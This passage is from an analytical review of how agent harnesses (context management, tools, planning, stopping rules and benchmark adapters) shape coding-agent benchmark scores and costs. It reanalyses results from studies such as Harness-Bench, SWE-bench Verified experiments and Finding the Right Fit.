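Their argument comes from control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does. The model sees only what the harness puts into its context, so it can correct a mistake only if the context includes evidence of it. Suppose an agent working on the Django username bug edits the wrong file, and the harness cuts off the test log just before the failure. A stronger model would be less likely to edit the wrong file, but if it did, it couldn't learn of the mistake from the truncated log.

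Zhang and colleagues attribute three properties to the harness alone. An agent is stable if its expected distance from the goal doesn't grow from one step to the next. Context drift is how far the context has moved from its starting content, which they treat as a sign that relevant information is getting lost. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the model receiving a corrective message.

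The claim that none of these depends on the model goes too far, since a model can rerun a command, keep notes in a file or set its own time limits. Drift also may not indicate a problem, because an agent's context should change once it has found the faulty file. Zhang and colleagues propose ways to measure all three properties but didn't use them in their experiment, so their scores can support the claim about variance but don't confirm the explanation for it.

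Their practical proposals don't depend on the theory. They want every benchmark submission to include a "harness card" describing the harness under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card for their own fullest harness includes a limit of 50 steps, a context of 32,000 tokens with summaries of older steps, and up to three attempts at a failed tool call. On ARC-AGI-3, readers would have learned from such a card that the standard harness threw away the model's reasoning.

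A card doesn't show how much a difference matters, so they also propose a minimum experiment of two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, grading and stopping rules. Four scores are enough to calculate the interaction but rarely enough to measure it well. If reruns flip a share φ of *N* tasks, rerun noise alone gives the difference between the two harness gaps a standard deviation of

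√(2φ/*N*).

At the 13% flip rate that Liu and Han found on hard tasks, this is about 5 points on 100 tasks. With one run per pairing, the experiment would fail to detect a true 10-point interaction about half the time.

### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues tested their thesis on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the whole history, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one summarised old steps, searched them for relevant passages, retried failed calls and offered fewer tools. The full one also checked its work at each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Each pairing of model and harness ran twice, and the table shows the average pass rates.

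| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The model averages differ from the overall average by 0.1, 0.9 and −0.9 points, a variance of about 0.6. The harness averages differ from it by −4.9, −0.1 and 5.1 points, a variance of 16.7. The interaction is the difference left after adding the model and harness effects to the overall average. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, that sum is 63.2, and the actual score is 2.3 points higher. The average of the squares of all nine such differences is 1.8. The harness accounts for 88% of the variance in this grid, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

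Zhang and colleagues summarise the same grid with a ratio of 7.8, which compares variance across harnesses with variance across models. They calculate the variance across harnesses for each model (29.6, 12.2 and 13.7) and divide the average, 18.48, by the average variance across models for each harness (1.7, 1.2 and 4.2), which is 2.37. Both averages include the interaction variance of about 1.8, on top of 16.7 for harnesses and 0.6 for models. Without the interaction, the ratio would be about 30.

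We can't infer much about models and harnesses in general from either ratio. The researchers picked these three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were close (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which keeps the denominator small. They built harnesses ranging from bare to elaborate, which makes the numerator large. Choosing similar models is legitimate because the thesis covers only comparable ones, but it also makes the result partly true by construction. The ratio grows without limit as the models become more alike. Zhang and colleagues say they don't consider 7.8 universal and that nobody has yet defined "comparable" precisely.

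Noise makes the ratio even less certain. If 7% of tasks flip on a rerun, as on Liu and Han's larger task set, chance would contribute about half of the 2.37. The harness effect is far too large to be noise. However, the two runs of each pairing never differ by more than one task in 100. If 7% of tasks flipped, the chance of such close agreement in all nine pairings would be less than one in a thousand.

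In six of the grid's nine comparisons, two models also change order between two harnesses. These reversals are weak evidence of interaction, because three equally good models, ordered by luck in each harness, would produce 4.5 reversals on average. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

All three models in the experiment scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one. This gain matters to someone building a harness from scratch. The difference is smaller for a person choosing between Claude Code and OpenCode, because both already have most of what the minimal harness lacked.

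### Different samples, different answers

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks in 55 professional fields, collected with help from over 250 experts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, report that a follow-up analysis by two of the benchmark's developers found a larger spread across models than across harnesses. The three-by-three grid showed the opposite, but the results don't conflict, because the grid used three models of nearly equal strength and the follow-up used models of varied strength. The choice of tasks can also hide both effects. On the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, the average configuration fully passed fewer than 1% of the tasks, which left almost no room for scores to differ between models or harnesses.

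A single dataset can support both answers. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work, data analysis, programming and similar jobs. The current version runs ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, once each, and awards partial credit. The variances below are calculated from its published averages and spreads, which give only the sum of the harness effect and the interaction. The thesis of Zhang and colleagues is about how that sum compares with the model effect.

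| Models included | Model | Harness plus interaction |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 27.3 | 25.8 |
| Without Qwen3.8 | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| Without Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

With all ten models included, the model matters about as much as the harness and the interaction together. Without Qwen3.8, the weakest model, the model matters two and a half times as much as they do. If Gemma 4, the second weakest, is also left out, the harness and the interaction matter more than twice as much as the model. Each configuration was run only once, so some of the 4.3 must be noise. The results of the other eight models are the same in all three rows, so no single row shows whether models or harnesses matter more.

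Qwen3.8 has such influence because it performed poorly in one harness, Goose, where it scored about 39 points lower than in OpenCode. Its median trial in Goose used only five requests, compared with 10 to 18 elsewhere, so it was probably stopping early.

The ranking of harnesses also changed between versions of Harness-Bench. The original, from May 2026, ran eight models in six harnesses on 106 tasks. NanoBot came first with 76.2 and OpenClaw last with 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. In the current version, Yao and colleagues also report averages for eight overlapping groups of tasks. NanoBot is last in every group, and OpenClaw is usually near the middle. The tasks, models and scoring all changed between the two versions. The original score multiplied task completion by a language model's rating of how well the agent had worked, whereas the current score depends only on the finished product.

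*How good is your harness?* applies a statistical model to Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model. This result also depends on which models and harnesses are compared, because adding a very weak one lowers the average from which the gain is measured.

### When the ranking of models reverses

*Finding the Right Fit* has the clearest reversals. Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi, and a coding agent they assembled from the open framework openJiuwen. They used 120 tasks from TUA-Bench (general terminal work), 99 from ALE-CLI (a command-line version of *Agents' Last Exam*) and 63 from Terminal-Bench 4. Splitting the variance in their published scores gives the following.

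| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| ALE-CLI | 8.3 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 294.9 | 5.8 | 33.4 |

The models and harnesses are the same in each row. On the first two benchmarks, the model, the harness and their interaction account for about equal shares of the variance. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model accounts for most of it, because GPT-6 Astra averages 54% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%. Even there, the interaction is almost six times as large as the harness effect, so knowing which harness is best on average would be little help in choosing one for a particular model.

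The gap between two models' scores can depend on the harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of the 63 tasks in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In Pi, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each configuration ran only once, so Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands could be luck. But the gap between the models shifted by 38 percentage points from one harness to the other, about six times the standard deviation expected from rerun noise if 13% of tasks change outcome between runs.

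For four of the five models, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another. The fifth, Kimi K3, scored highest in openJiuwen on all three. The harness's lead of 5.6 to 11.1 points didn't depend on a few unusual tasks, but some of it may come from the setup. On two of the benchmarks, Li and colleagues had openJiuwen remind the model of the time remaining. On Terminal-Bench 4, connection errors at the provider interrupted 25 of Kimi's 62 trials in Pi, and those trials counted as failures.

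Li and colleagues also compared trials in which one model attempted the same task in different harnesses. In one task, Kimi had to move a text box in an image. Kimi started the image editor GIMP without the command that closes it, so GIMP waited for more input. In the Pi harness, whose shell has no default time limit, the trial hung until the 40-minute deadline. The openJiuwen harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found its mistake, checked the image and passed.

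This fits the feedback argument, since the same model recovers when the harness returns the error and fails when it doesn't. But GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limit on over half of its shell commands in Pi, the harness where it scored best on ALE-CLI and Terminal-Bench 4. How long a problem goes unnoticed therefore depends on the model's behavior as well as the harness.

Of the vendors' own harnesses, Claude Code scores 5 to 8 points above the average of the four alternatives on every benchmark, and Codex scores within 2 points of that average. Li and colleagues instead compare each vendor's harness with the best of the four alternatives, and Codex then loses on all three benchmarks and Claude Code on one. This comparison favors the alternatives, because the best of four noisy scores is partly due to luck.

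Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured an interaction between model and harness using far more repetition, though on only one task, their flight-delay program. They replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 in three harnesses and ran each pairing 52 times. The improvement in Pi was more than twice as large as in either of the other harnesses, a difference of about three standard errors. When they tested the finished programs on flights from a later year, Pi's advantage was no longer clear.

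Interactions between models and harnesses matter to a buyer only if they carry over to new tasks. Yao and colleagues tested whether they do by choosing harnesses on some of their tasks and measuring the results on the rest. Choosing the best harness for each model, instead of one harness for all, increased the share of tasks with full marks by about 2.5 percentage points but left the average score almost unchanged.

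### Costs across the grid

HarnessTax (Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Each pairing of model and harness attempted 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, three times each. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that the harness affected cost far more than success. The strongest pairing succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on SWE-bench Lite, so among the best pairings only cost could still vary much. The research institute imec reaches a similar conclusion in *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, which reports that the choice of model and harness can double the cost of a solved task from $0.35 to $0.70. It warns that looping agents and caching faults can also greatly affect the bill.

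Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of tasks in Pi at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. It made 2,560 model calls in Pi and 11,879 in DeepSeek Harness. Claude Opus 5 solved 30% of tasks in Pi at $20.28 per task, so Pi doesn't keep costs low with every model.

In Harness-Bench, GPT Sol scored 6.6 points lower in NanoBot than in OpenClaw and cost three times as much. It sent more than 40 requests on 85 of the 274 tasks in NanoBot, and on none in the other six harnesses. A developer who saw this pattern in the logs could probably fix it, which would lower the cost and improve quality.

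In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the full harness scored at least as high as the minimal one with GPT-5.4 and cost less in total, $23.05 compared with $34.19. The whole saving came from moving from the minimal harness to the improved one, which brought the bill down to $22.19. The checking and recovery that the full harness adds raised the bill on all three models. They added 5 points for under a dollar on GPT-5.4, and 9 points on GLM-5.1, where the bill rose from $13.86 to $21.39.

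A model with cheaper tokens can also cost more per correct answer. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on questions that need web research and other tools. On the easier questions, in the simple ReAct loop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.44 per correct answer and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.24. Sonnet's tokens are cheaper, but it used more of them and got fewer answers right.

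### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

A capable model may be able to work around missing tools or confusing error messages, so the choice of harness might matter less as models improve. Yao and colleagues found some support for this in both versions of Harness-Bench. In the current version, the rank correlation between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across harnesses is −0.76, so models with higher scores tend to vary less. Without Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the correlation among the remaining eight models is −0.52, which is not statistically significant.

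The pattern disappears when only perfectly completed tasks count. The correlation is then +0.16, and the share of tasks that GPT Sol, the highest-scoring model, completes perfectly still differs by 9 points between its best and worst harness. A strong model may do most of a task in any harness but miss a final requirement in some of them. The harness therefore matters more to someone who needs a finished product than the average scores suggest.

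*EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks such as comparing products and making plans, includes results for two models from one company in two harnesses. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of the tasks in Codex and 13% in Qwen Code. The stronger GPT-6 Sol passed 39% in Codex and 32% in Qwen Code, so the gap between harnesses shrank from 15 tasks to five. Sol ran at high effort in Codex but at medium effort in Qwen Code, so equal settings might narrow the gap for Sol further.

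Ramp, a business finance software company, ran models both in their vendors' harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reanalysed Ramp's results for 13 models. Models that ranked higher on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index tended to lose less in the generic harness. For example, GPT-6 Luna's score dropped from 52.4% to 42.6%, while Claude Fable 5.2's dropped from 73.4% to 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5's rose by 3.4 points.

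The relationship is suggestive but weak (p = 0.051), and model strength accounts for about 30% of the variation in the losses. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, 42 and 41, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The vendors' harnesses also differ, so a small loss may reflect a strong model or a vendor harness that adds little. micjm points out that Ramp benefits commercially from the attention such posts bring, so an independent replication would be useful.

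Starace's study is the most direct test, because he registered his predictions publicly before collecting the data. One prediction was that frontier models would show smaller gaps between harnesses than mid-tier models. Besides ReAct, he used a harness that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and another that writes a complete plan before carrying it out. He ran each combination of model and harness three times on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness, excluding trials affected by a fault in Anthropic's service.

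| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On Level 1, the prediction holds within the Claude family, where the gap shrinks from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest. On Level 2, Opus has the widest gap of all. Starace concludes that the prediction was wrong about the direction and that the effect of the harness won't necessarily fade as models improve.

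Opus's 28-point gap on Level 2 leaves out the trials with the fault. If those trials count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points, less than Haiku's 20. Leaving them out is fair only if the fault was equally likely on easy and hard questions, but it came from the tool that fetches web pages, which some questions need more than others. ReAct, Opus's worst harness on Level 2, also had a web browser in place of the search tool in the other two harnesses. Those two shared a set of tools and improved Opus's odds of success by similar amounts, so the tools may explain as much as the planning. All models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made a written plan more useful than usual.

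There is a simple mathematical basis for the broader counterargument that harder tasks restore a strong model's dependence on its harness. Suppose a better harness doubles the odds of success. A model that solves 50% of the tasks would then solve 67%, but one that solves 95% would rise only to 97%. The harness seems to matter less to the stronger model because few failures are left to fix. On harder tasks, the stronger model may solve only 50%, and the better harness would then add 17 points. A model that solves 5% would rise only to about 10%, so very weak results can also hide a harness effect.

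The results of *Finding the Right Fit* mostly agree. The gap between Claude Opus 5's best and worst harness is 7 points on TUA-Bench, 10 on ALE-CLI and 27 on Terminal-Bench 4. Four of the five models have their widest gap on Terminal-Bench 4. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Pro, solves almost nothing there. Terminal-Bench 4 scores are noisier because it has fewer tasks and gives no partial credit. The noise could explain why GPT-6 Astra's gap grows from 5 to 11 points, but not the change in Claude's.

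## Experiments that change one part of a harness

Two complete harnesses differ in dozens of ways, so comparing them seldom shows which difference mattered. An ablation changes one part of a harness, such as its tools or its way of shortening the conversation, and keeps the rest fixed.

### Context management

A harness that never shortens the conversation has to stop when the conversation fills the model's context window. With a preamble of *P* tokens and *d* new tokens per step, a window of *W* tokens has room for about (*W* − *P*)/*d* steps. With mini-SWE-agent's 800-token preamble and 1,000 new tokens per step, that is 19 steps in a window of 20,480 tokens, 42 in 43,008 and 261 in 262,144. A 50-step bug fix is too long for the two smaller windows but fits easily in the largest. Shortening old messages should therefore help a lot in a small window and very little in a large one.

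Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two versions of one harness at these three window sizes, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first version keeps the whole conversation and stops when the window is full. The second starts shortening old tool results once the prompt fills half the window. It leaves the four newest results complete and keeps only the beginning and end of older ones, with less text the older they are. In one trial, this cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The second version also warns the model when it repeats a failing command or keeps reading without editing anything, and it prevents a few predictable mistakes with commands.

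| Context window (tokens) | Solved, first version | Solved, second version | Solved only by first | Solved only by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

With the smallest window, the first version averaged 19 model calls per task and the second 39. The second version therefore solved more tasks by working longer, without being more efficient. Total input rose from 37.8 million to 80.7 million tokens, or about 1.5 million for each additional task solved. With the largest window, fewer than 1% of tasks reached the limit, so the shortening could help very few of them. Three other open models also gained with the smallest window, and the most successful of them went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

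The experiment tests all the changes together, so it doesn't show exactly how much each one contributed. But the warnings also operate in the largest window, where the changes made no difference on these tasks, so the shortening probably accounts for most of the effect. The changes may help even in the largest window on FeatureBench, a harder benchmark. The second version passed more of the required tests there (30.7% compared with 23.9%), although both versions fully solved only five of the 183 tasks.

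In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested context management separately, running four open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 in their own harness. On SWE-bench Verified, context management raised the average pass rate by 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 points with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. As the window grew, the share of trials without context management that overflowed it fell from 78.7% to 8.7%. Context management seems to have helped by preventing these overflows. In the logs for the 32,000-token window, most trials without it ended while the model was still looking for the faulty code. Trials with it went through much the same stages but lasted long enough to reach the repair and the tests.

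The method of shortening affected the pass rate much less. One method replaces old tool output with a short placeholder, and another has the model summarise the oldest messages. A third, which uses placeholders first and summaries only if the conversation is still too long, had the lowest average cost at every window size. However, Fan and colleagues calculated costs using the same price for all input tokens. Editing old messages can forfeit the discount for cached tokens, so a different method might be cheapest in practice. They also gave models a tool for retrieving the removed text, but most models almost never used it, and it didn't raise the pass rate.

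These results may explain why mini-SWE-agent kept up with Claude Code in Liu and Han's experiments, even though it never shortens its history. Most trials probably fitted into the context window. The result could differ for someone running a model on a laptop, where memory limits the window. Claude Code's preamble alone would take up about four fifths of a 20,480-token window.

### Tools

The 2024 SWE-agent paper found that special tools for viewing and editing code raised the score by 10.7 points over a plain shell. Some later models do well with only a shell, but others don't. Fan and colleagues compared a full set of file and search tools, the same set without a planning tool, and bash alone. The table shows pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, with cost per task in brackets. Nemotron-3 is a family of Nvidia models in three sizes.

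| Model | All tools and planning | Bash only, with planning | All tools, no planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.6% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 46.6% ($0.25) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 67.8% ($3.31) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 69.0% ($4.65) |

The smallest Nemotron can't work reliably without the file tools. When it had only bash, it often called tools that had been removed, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench trials ended that way. The largest Nemotron solves slightly more tasks with bash alone, at less than half the cost. It combines several operations in one command, so it needs fewer calls.

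Mistral Medium 3.5 is a strong model, but it loses 23 points on SWE-bench Verified without the file tools. A third of its bash-only trials ended before it had edited anything. Some of the loss may come from the automatic check that the harness runs after each edit, which was removed along with the file tools. On Terminal-Bench, however, Mistral solved 43.8% of tasks with bash alone and 37.1% with all the tools. The difference is only six tasks, but it is consistent with how often the model used bash when it had every tool, which was for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench and 40% on SWE-bench. Bash alone therefore suits models that are fluent in shell commands, particularly on command-line work, and strong models aren't always fluent in them.

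*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took this further with newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Its barest harness has no system prompt and only two tools, bash and one for submitting the result. On 100 coding and terminal tasks, this harness was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex, which often cost twice as much. Many of the instructions it leaves out are about the user's experience, such as how to display data in a terminal.

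Giving an agent fewer tools doesn't always make it cheaper to run. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) compared three sets of tools inside Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and inside Codex with GPT-5.5. The sets were the product's default tools, the shell without the usual editing tools, and a single tool that runs Python and shell code and keeps variables between calls. They ran 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks three times each, and the pass rates never differed significantly.

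The single tool cost 24.6% less than the cheaper of the other two sets for Claude Code on computation, and 19.9% less for Codex on SWE-bench. In the other two cases it cost 6.7% less and 14.4% more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Codex saved money by putting several operations into one script and printing less of the output. Claude Code had to write a Python script for every file edit, which raised its output on SWE-bench by 40%. The shell was the most expensive of the three sets for Codex on SWE-bench, so the saving there came from combining operations, and removing tools alone slightly raised the cost.

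### Planning and stopping

Fan and colleagues' planning tool has the model write a plan at the start and update it as it works. The harness shows the model the current plan at every step. Planning raised the smallest Nemotron's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 11.6 points because it kept the model working longer. The median trial went from five turns to 40, and the share of trials that ended without an edit fell from 69% to 28%.

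Stronger models don't give up so early. For the largest Nemotron, planning shortened the median trial from 108 turns to 74, mostly by reducing the checking after an edit. This cut its cost by 30%, and Mistral's cost fell by 32%. Their pass rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points respectively, but these drops are small enough to be chance, as each setting ran only once per task. If Nemotron's 2-point loss is real, planning saves about $49 for each success lost, which could be a poor bargain for a company that values a fixed bug highly.

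The rules for ending a trial can also waste a model's work. OpenHands stops when the model repeats the same failing action several times. In the logs Li and colleagues examined, this rule ended 55 trials, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept leaving out a required part of an edit command. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. In one Kimi K3 trial, the model had already worked out a solution that passed in two other harnesses, but OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. Lewis's harness warns the model in such cases and lets it continue.

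Harnesses also differ in how they handle replies that reach the length limit. Pi ends the trial, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 trials this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. A trial that Pi ends has no chance of recovering, but only an experiment that changes this rule alone could show how many of those points openJiuwen gained by resuming.

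### Connecting a harness to a benchmark

A benchmark needs an adapter, a program that gives the task to the harness and collects the result. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested two adapters for OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that its developers didn't build for SWE-bench. With the same model, GLM 5.1, and the same 350 tasks, OpenClaw solved 19.3% with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. These are averages of three runs. (The slightly different figures that Liu and Han cite come from an earlier version of the paper.)

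The minimal adapter required the model to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists line numbers and the lines around each change. One wrong number or missing line break can make a patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches couldn't be applied. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and then used Git, the version-control program, to produce the patch. The rate of these failures dropped below 1.5%.

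Among the trials without this failure, the minimal adapter succeeded in about 62% (19.3/30.9). This is much closer to the full adapter's score, although the usable patches may have come disproportionately from easy tasks. Most of the 52-point gap therefore comes from whether the benchmark could read the agent's answer. A programmer using OpenClaw would never see this problem, because the edited files would already be on their computer, but a leaderboard score of 19.3% would make the harness look terrible.

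Large differences remained after Zheng and colleagues gave seven harnesses full adapters. The best and worst were about 10 points apart on GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 24 points apart on Qwen 3.6-flash. These harnesses are less alike than the three coding products that Liu and Han compared. GenericAgent had the lowest score and the lowest cost on every model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 250 tasks for $12, while Hermes Agent solved 286 for $36, so each additional solved task cost about 67 cents.

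The task environment can also inflate scores. In many tasks, the repository copy still contained its later history, including the real fix. Deleting that history lowered OpenClaw's score by 8 points with Opus 4.7 and by 5 with Kimi 2.6. If the history had stayed, a harness that encourages the model to search it would have had an unfair advantage.

### Training a model in one harness

Developers often fine-tune open models on recordings of successful trials, and most public collections of such recordings come from OpenHands. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran several of the resulting models in other harnesses. The table shows pass rates on SWE-bench Verified for two models trained on OpenHands recordings and for their base models. Most of the OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, so differences in setup may explain some of the gaps.

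| Harness | Qwen3-30B (base) | Nebius, trained from Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-32B (base) | SWE-Lego, trained from Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 23.2% | 44.2% |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 18.4% | 8.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 8.0% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. It outscores its base model in every harness, but the training added 24.5 points in OpenHands and only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. A company that chose this model for its OpenHands score and then ran it in mini-SWE-agent would lose most of the benefit of that training.

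SWE-Lego doesn't follow this pattern. Training raised its score more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). Its score collapsed in OpenCode because it writes tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't read. In most of its trials there, the harness found no valid action.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the loss from changing harness to planning, broadly defined as how an agent divides up its work and when it moves from reading to editing. Asking two models to write a plan first added only about 2 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Giving the models plans from a stronger model added more than they had lost. But those plans also reflect the stronger model's better understanding of the bug, so they would probably help in a familiar harness too.

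Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, can also take place inside a particular harness. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B inside four unmodified products. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 22.6 points in Codex, 6.2 in Pi, 4.8 in Claude Code and 0.6 in Qwen Code. The gain may have been smallest in Qwen Code because that harness is made for Qwen models and the model already knew how to use it. Codex was unfamiliar, so the model had much more to learn.

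In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this with a larger Qwen model. The model gained most in OpenCode, where its score had started lowest, rising from 57.2% to 66.6%. The gap between its best and worst harnesses shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8. Some of the apparent difference in quality between harnesses may therefore come from the model's familiarity with them, which the model's developer can change.

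A model can also come to rely on parts of the harness it was trained in. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes *HarnessAdapt-RL*, a method that changes a harness's tools and automatic checks while the model trains in it. Removing the added tools and checks after training lowered the model's pass rate by up to 7.7 points, but the model kept its gains from written guidance after that guidance was removed.

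### Thirty-five releases of one product

Developers update commercial harnesses often. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five popular products. They then ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate did not improve significantly, but the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls as the earlier ones.

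Fifty tasks are too few to compare one release with the next. If 13% of tasks flip on a rerun, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. A steady trend is easier to detect because all 35 releases contribute to it. Under the same assumption, even one run per release would detect a total rise of about 6 points 80% of the time. The result is good evidence against a large improvement on this kind of task, but the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. Some of the work on these releases may have gone into features for interactive use or support for models newer than the one tested.

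Releases with many new features tended to have higher pass rates and higher token use. Changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model coincided most often with a drop in quality. These are correlations among 35 releases, but it makes sense that the parts that determine what the model sees are the riskiest to change. All the harmful changes that Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe had passed the project's automatic tests, which check whether the software works, not whether the agent still solves problems.

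Users often blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update. Keeping the old harness and running the same tasks in both versions would show whether they are right. Zheng and colleagues offer an 80-task version of their benchmark for such checks, at about a quarter of the full cost. With a 13% flip rate, it would reliably detect only drops of 11 points or more.

### Cutting the cost

Even with the cache discount, the cost of resending the conversation with every call adds up. At the prices Park and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 5.5, rereading 100,000 cached tokens costs 2.2 cents, as much as writing 1,000 new ones. If an agent requests five independent searches in one call instead of five, the model rereads the conversation once instead of five times. In the longest sessions they examined, rereading accounted for up to 73% of the cost. Much of the reread text went unused, as the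 agents later referred to only 27% of the tokens in their tool results.

Park and colleagues responded with Agency, a layer added to an existing harness that can edit the context and change how the tools work. It removes old material, trims tool results before the model sees them, combines calls, makes files easier to find and separates unrelated parts of a job. It cut costs by up to 35% with what they call a marginal loss of accuracy. Even a small loss can matter. If the pass rate fell by one percentage point, a user running 100 tasks at $0.50 each would lose one success and save only $17.50.

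*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* measures three kinds of waste in the model's own actions: rereading code, rewriting nearly the same script, and repeating a test when nothing has changed. In one trial, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and got the same error each time. Together, these actions accounted for 7% of the cost in Claude Code and 21 to 23% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's editing tool shows the updated code after a change. In mini-SWE-agent, an edit through the shell may return nothing, so the model often reopens the file to check.

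The researchers tried three remedies on new tasks. A search tool that uses the structure of code raised costs by up to 28%, partly because its answers were long. Instructions that an agent wrote after studying its own logs cut costs by at most 22%, and were often too closely tied to particular trials. The researchers' own instructions were general enough to apply elsewhere, and cut costs by 8 to 42%, depending on the model, harness and benchmark. The largest saving exceeds the direct cost of the waste, possibly because skipping a step also removes its output from the input of every later call.

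### When the parts depend on each other

An ablation removes one part of a harness to measure what it adds, but the result depends on which other parts are present. Suppose that a plan and a warning about repeated commands can each keep a model from getting stuck. Removing either one would change little, because the other would still prevent the problem. A developer might then conclude that both are useless, even though removing both could make the agent perform much worse.

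Testing every combination avoids this mistake but becomes expensive. Fan and colleagues varied five kinds of context management, four window sizes, two sets of tools, and planning on or off, which makes 80 combinations for each model and benchmark. They ran 22 of these, and tested planning and tools only in the largest window, with context management switched on. For the smallest Nemotron, planning helped by extending the median trial from 5 turns to 40. In a window of 32,000 tokens without context management, the median trial ended after 20 to 30 turns, so planning would probably have helped much less there.

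How full the context window gets affects results in the same way. Lewis's package raised the number of solved tasks by 29 in the smallest window and lowered it by one in the largest, and neither result predicts the effect in a window of another size. Benchmark tasks may also fill less of the window than everyday use does. Park and colleagues collected benchmark trials that averaged between 19,000 and 62,000 tokens, depending on the model and the benchmark, while sessions in two public collections from real users averaged 99,000 and 140,000. A change to context management that makes no difference on SWE-bench could therefore help somebody who keeps one session open all day.

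## Automated search for better harnesses

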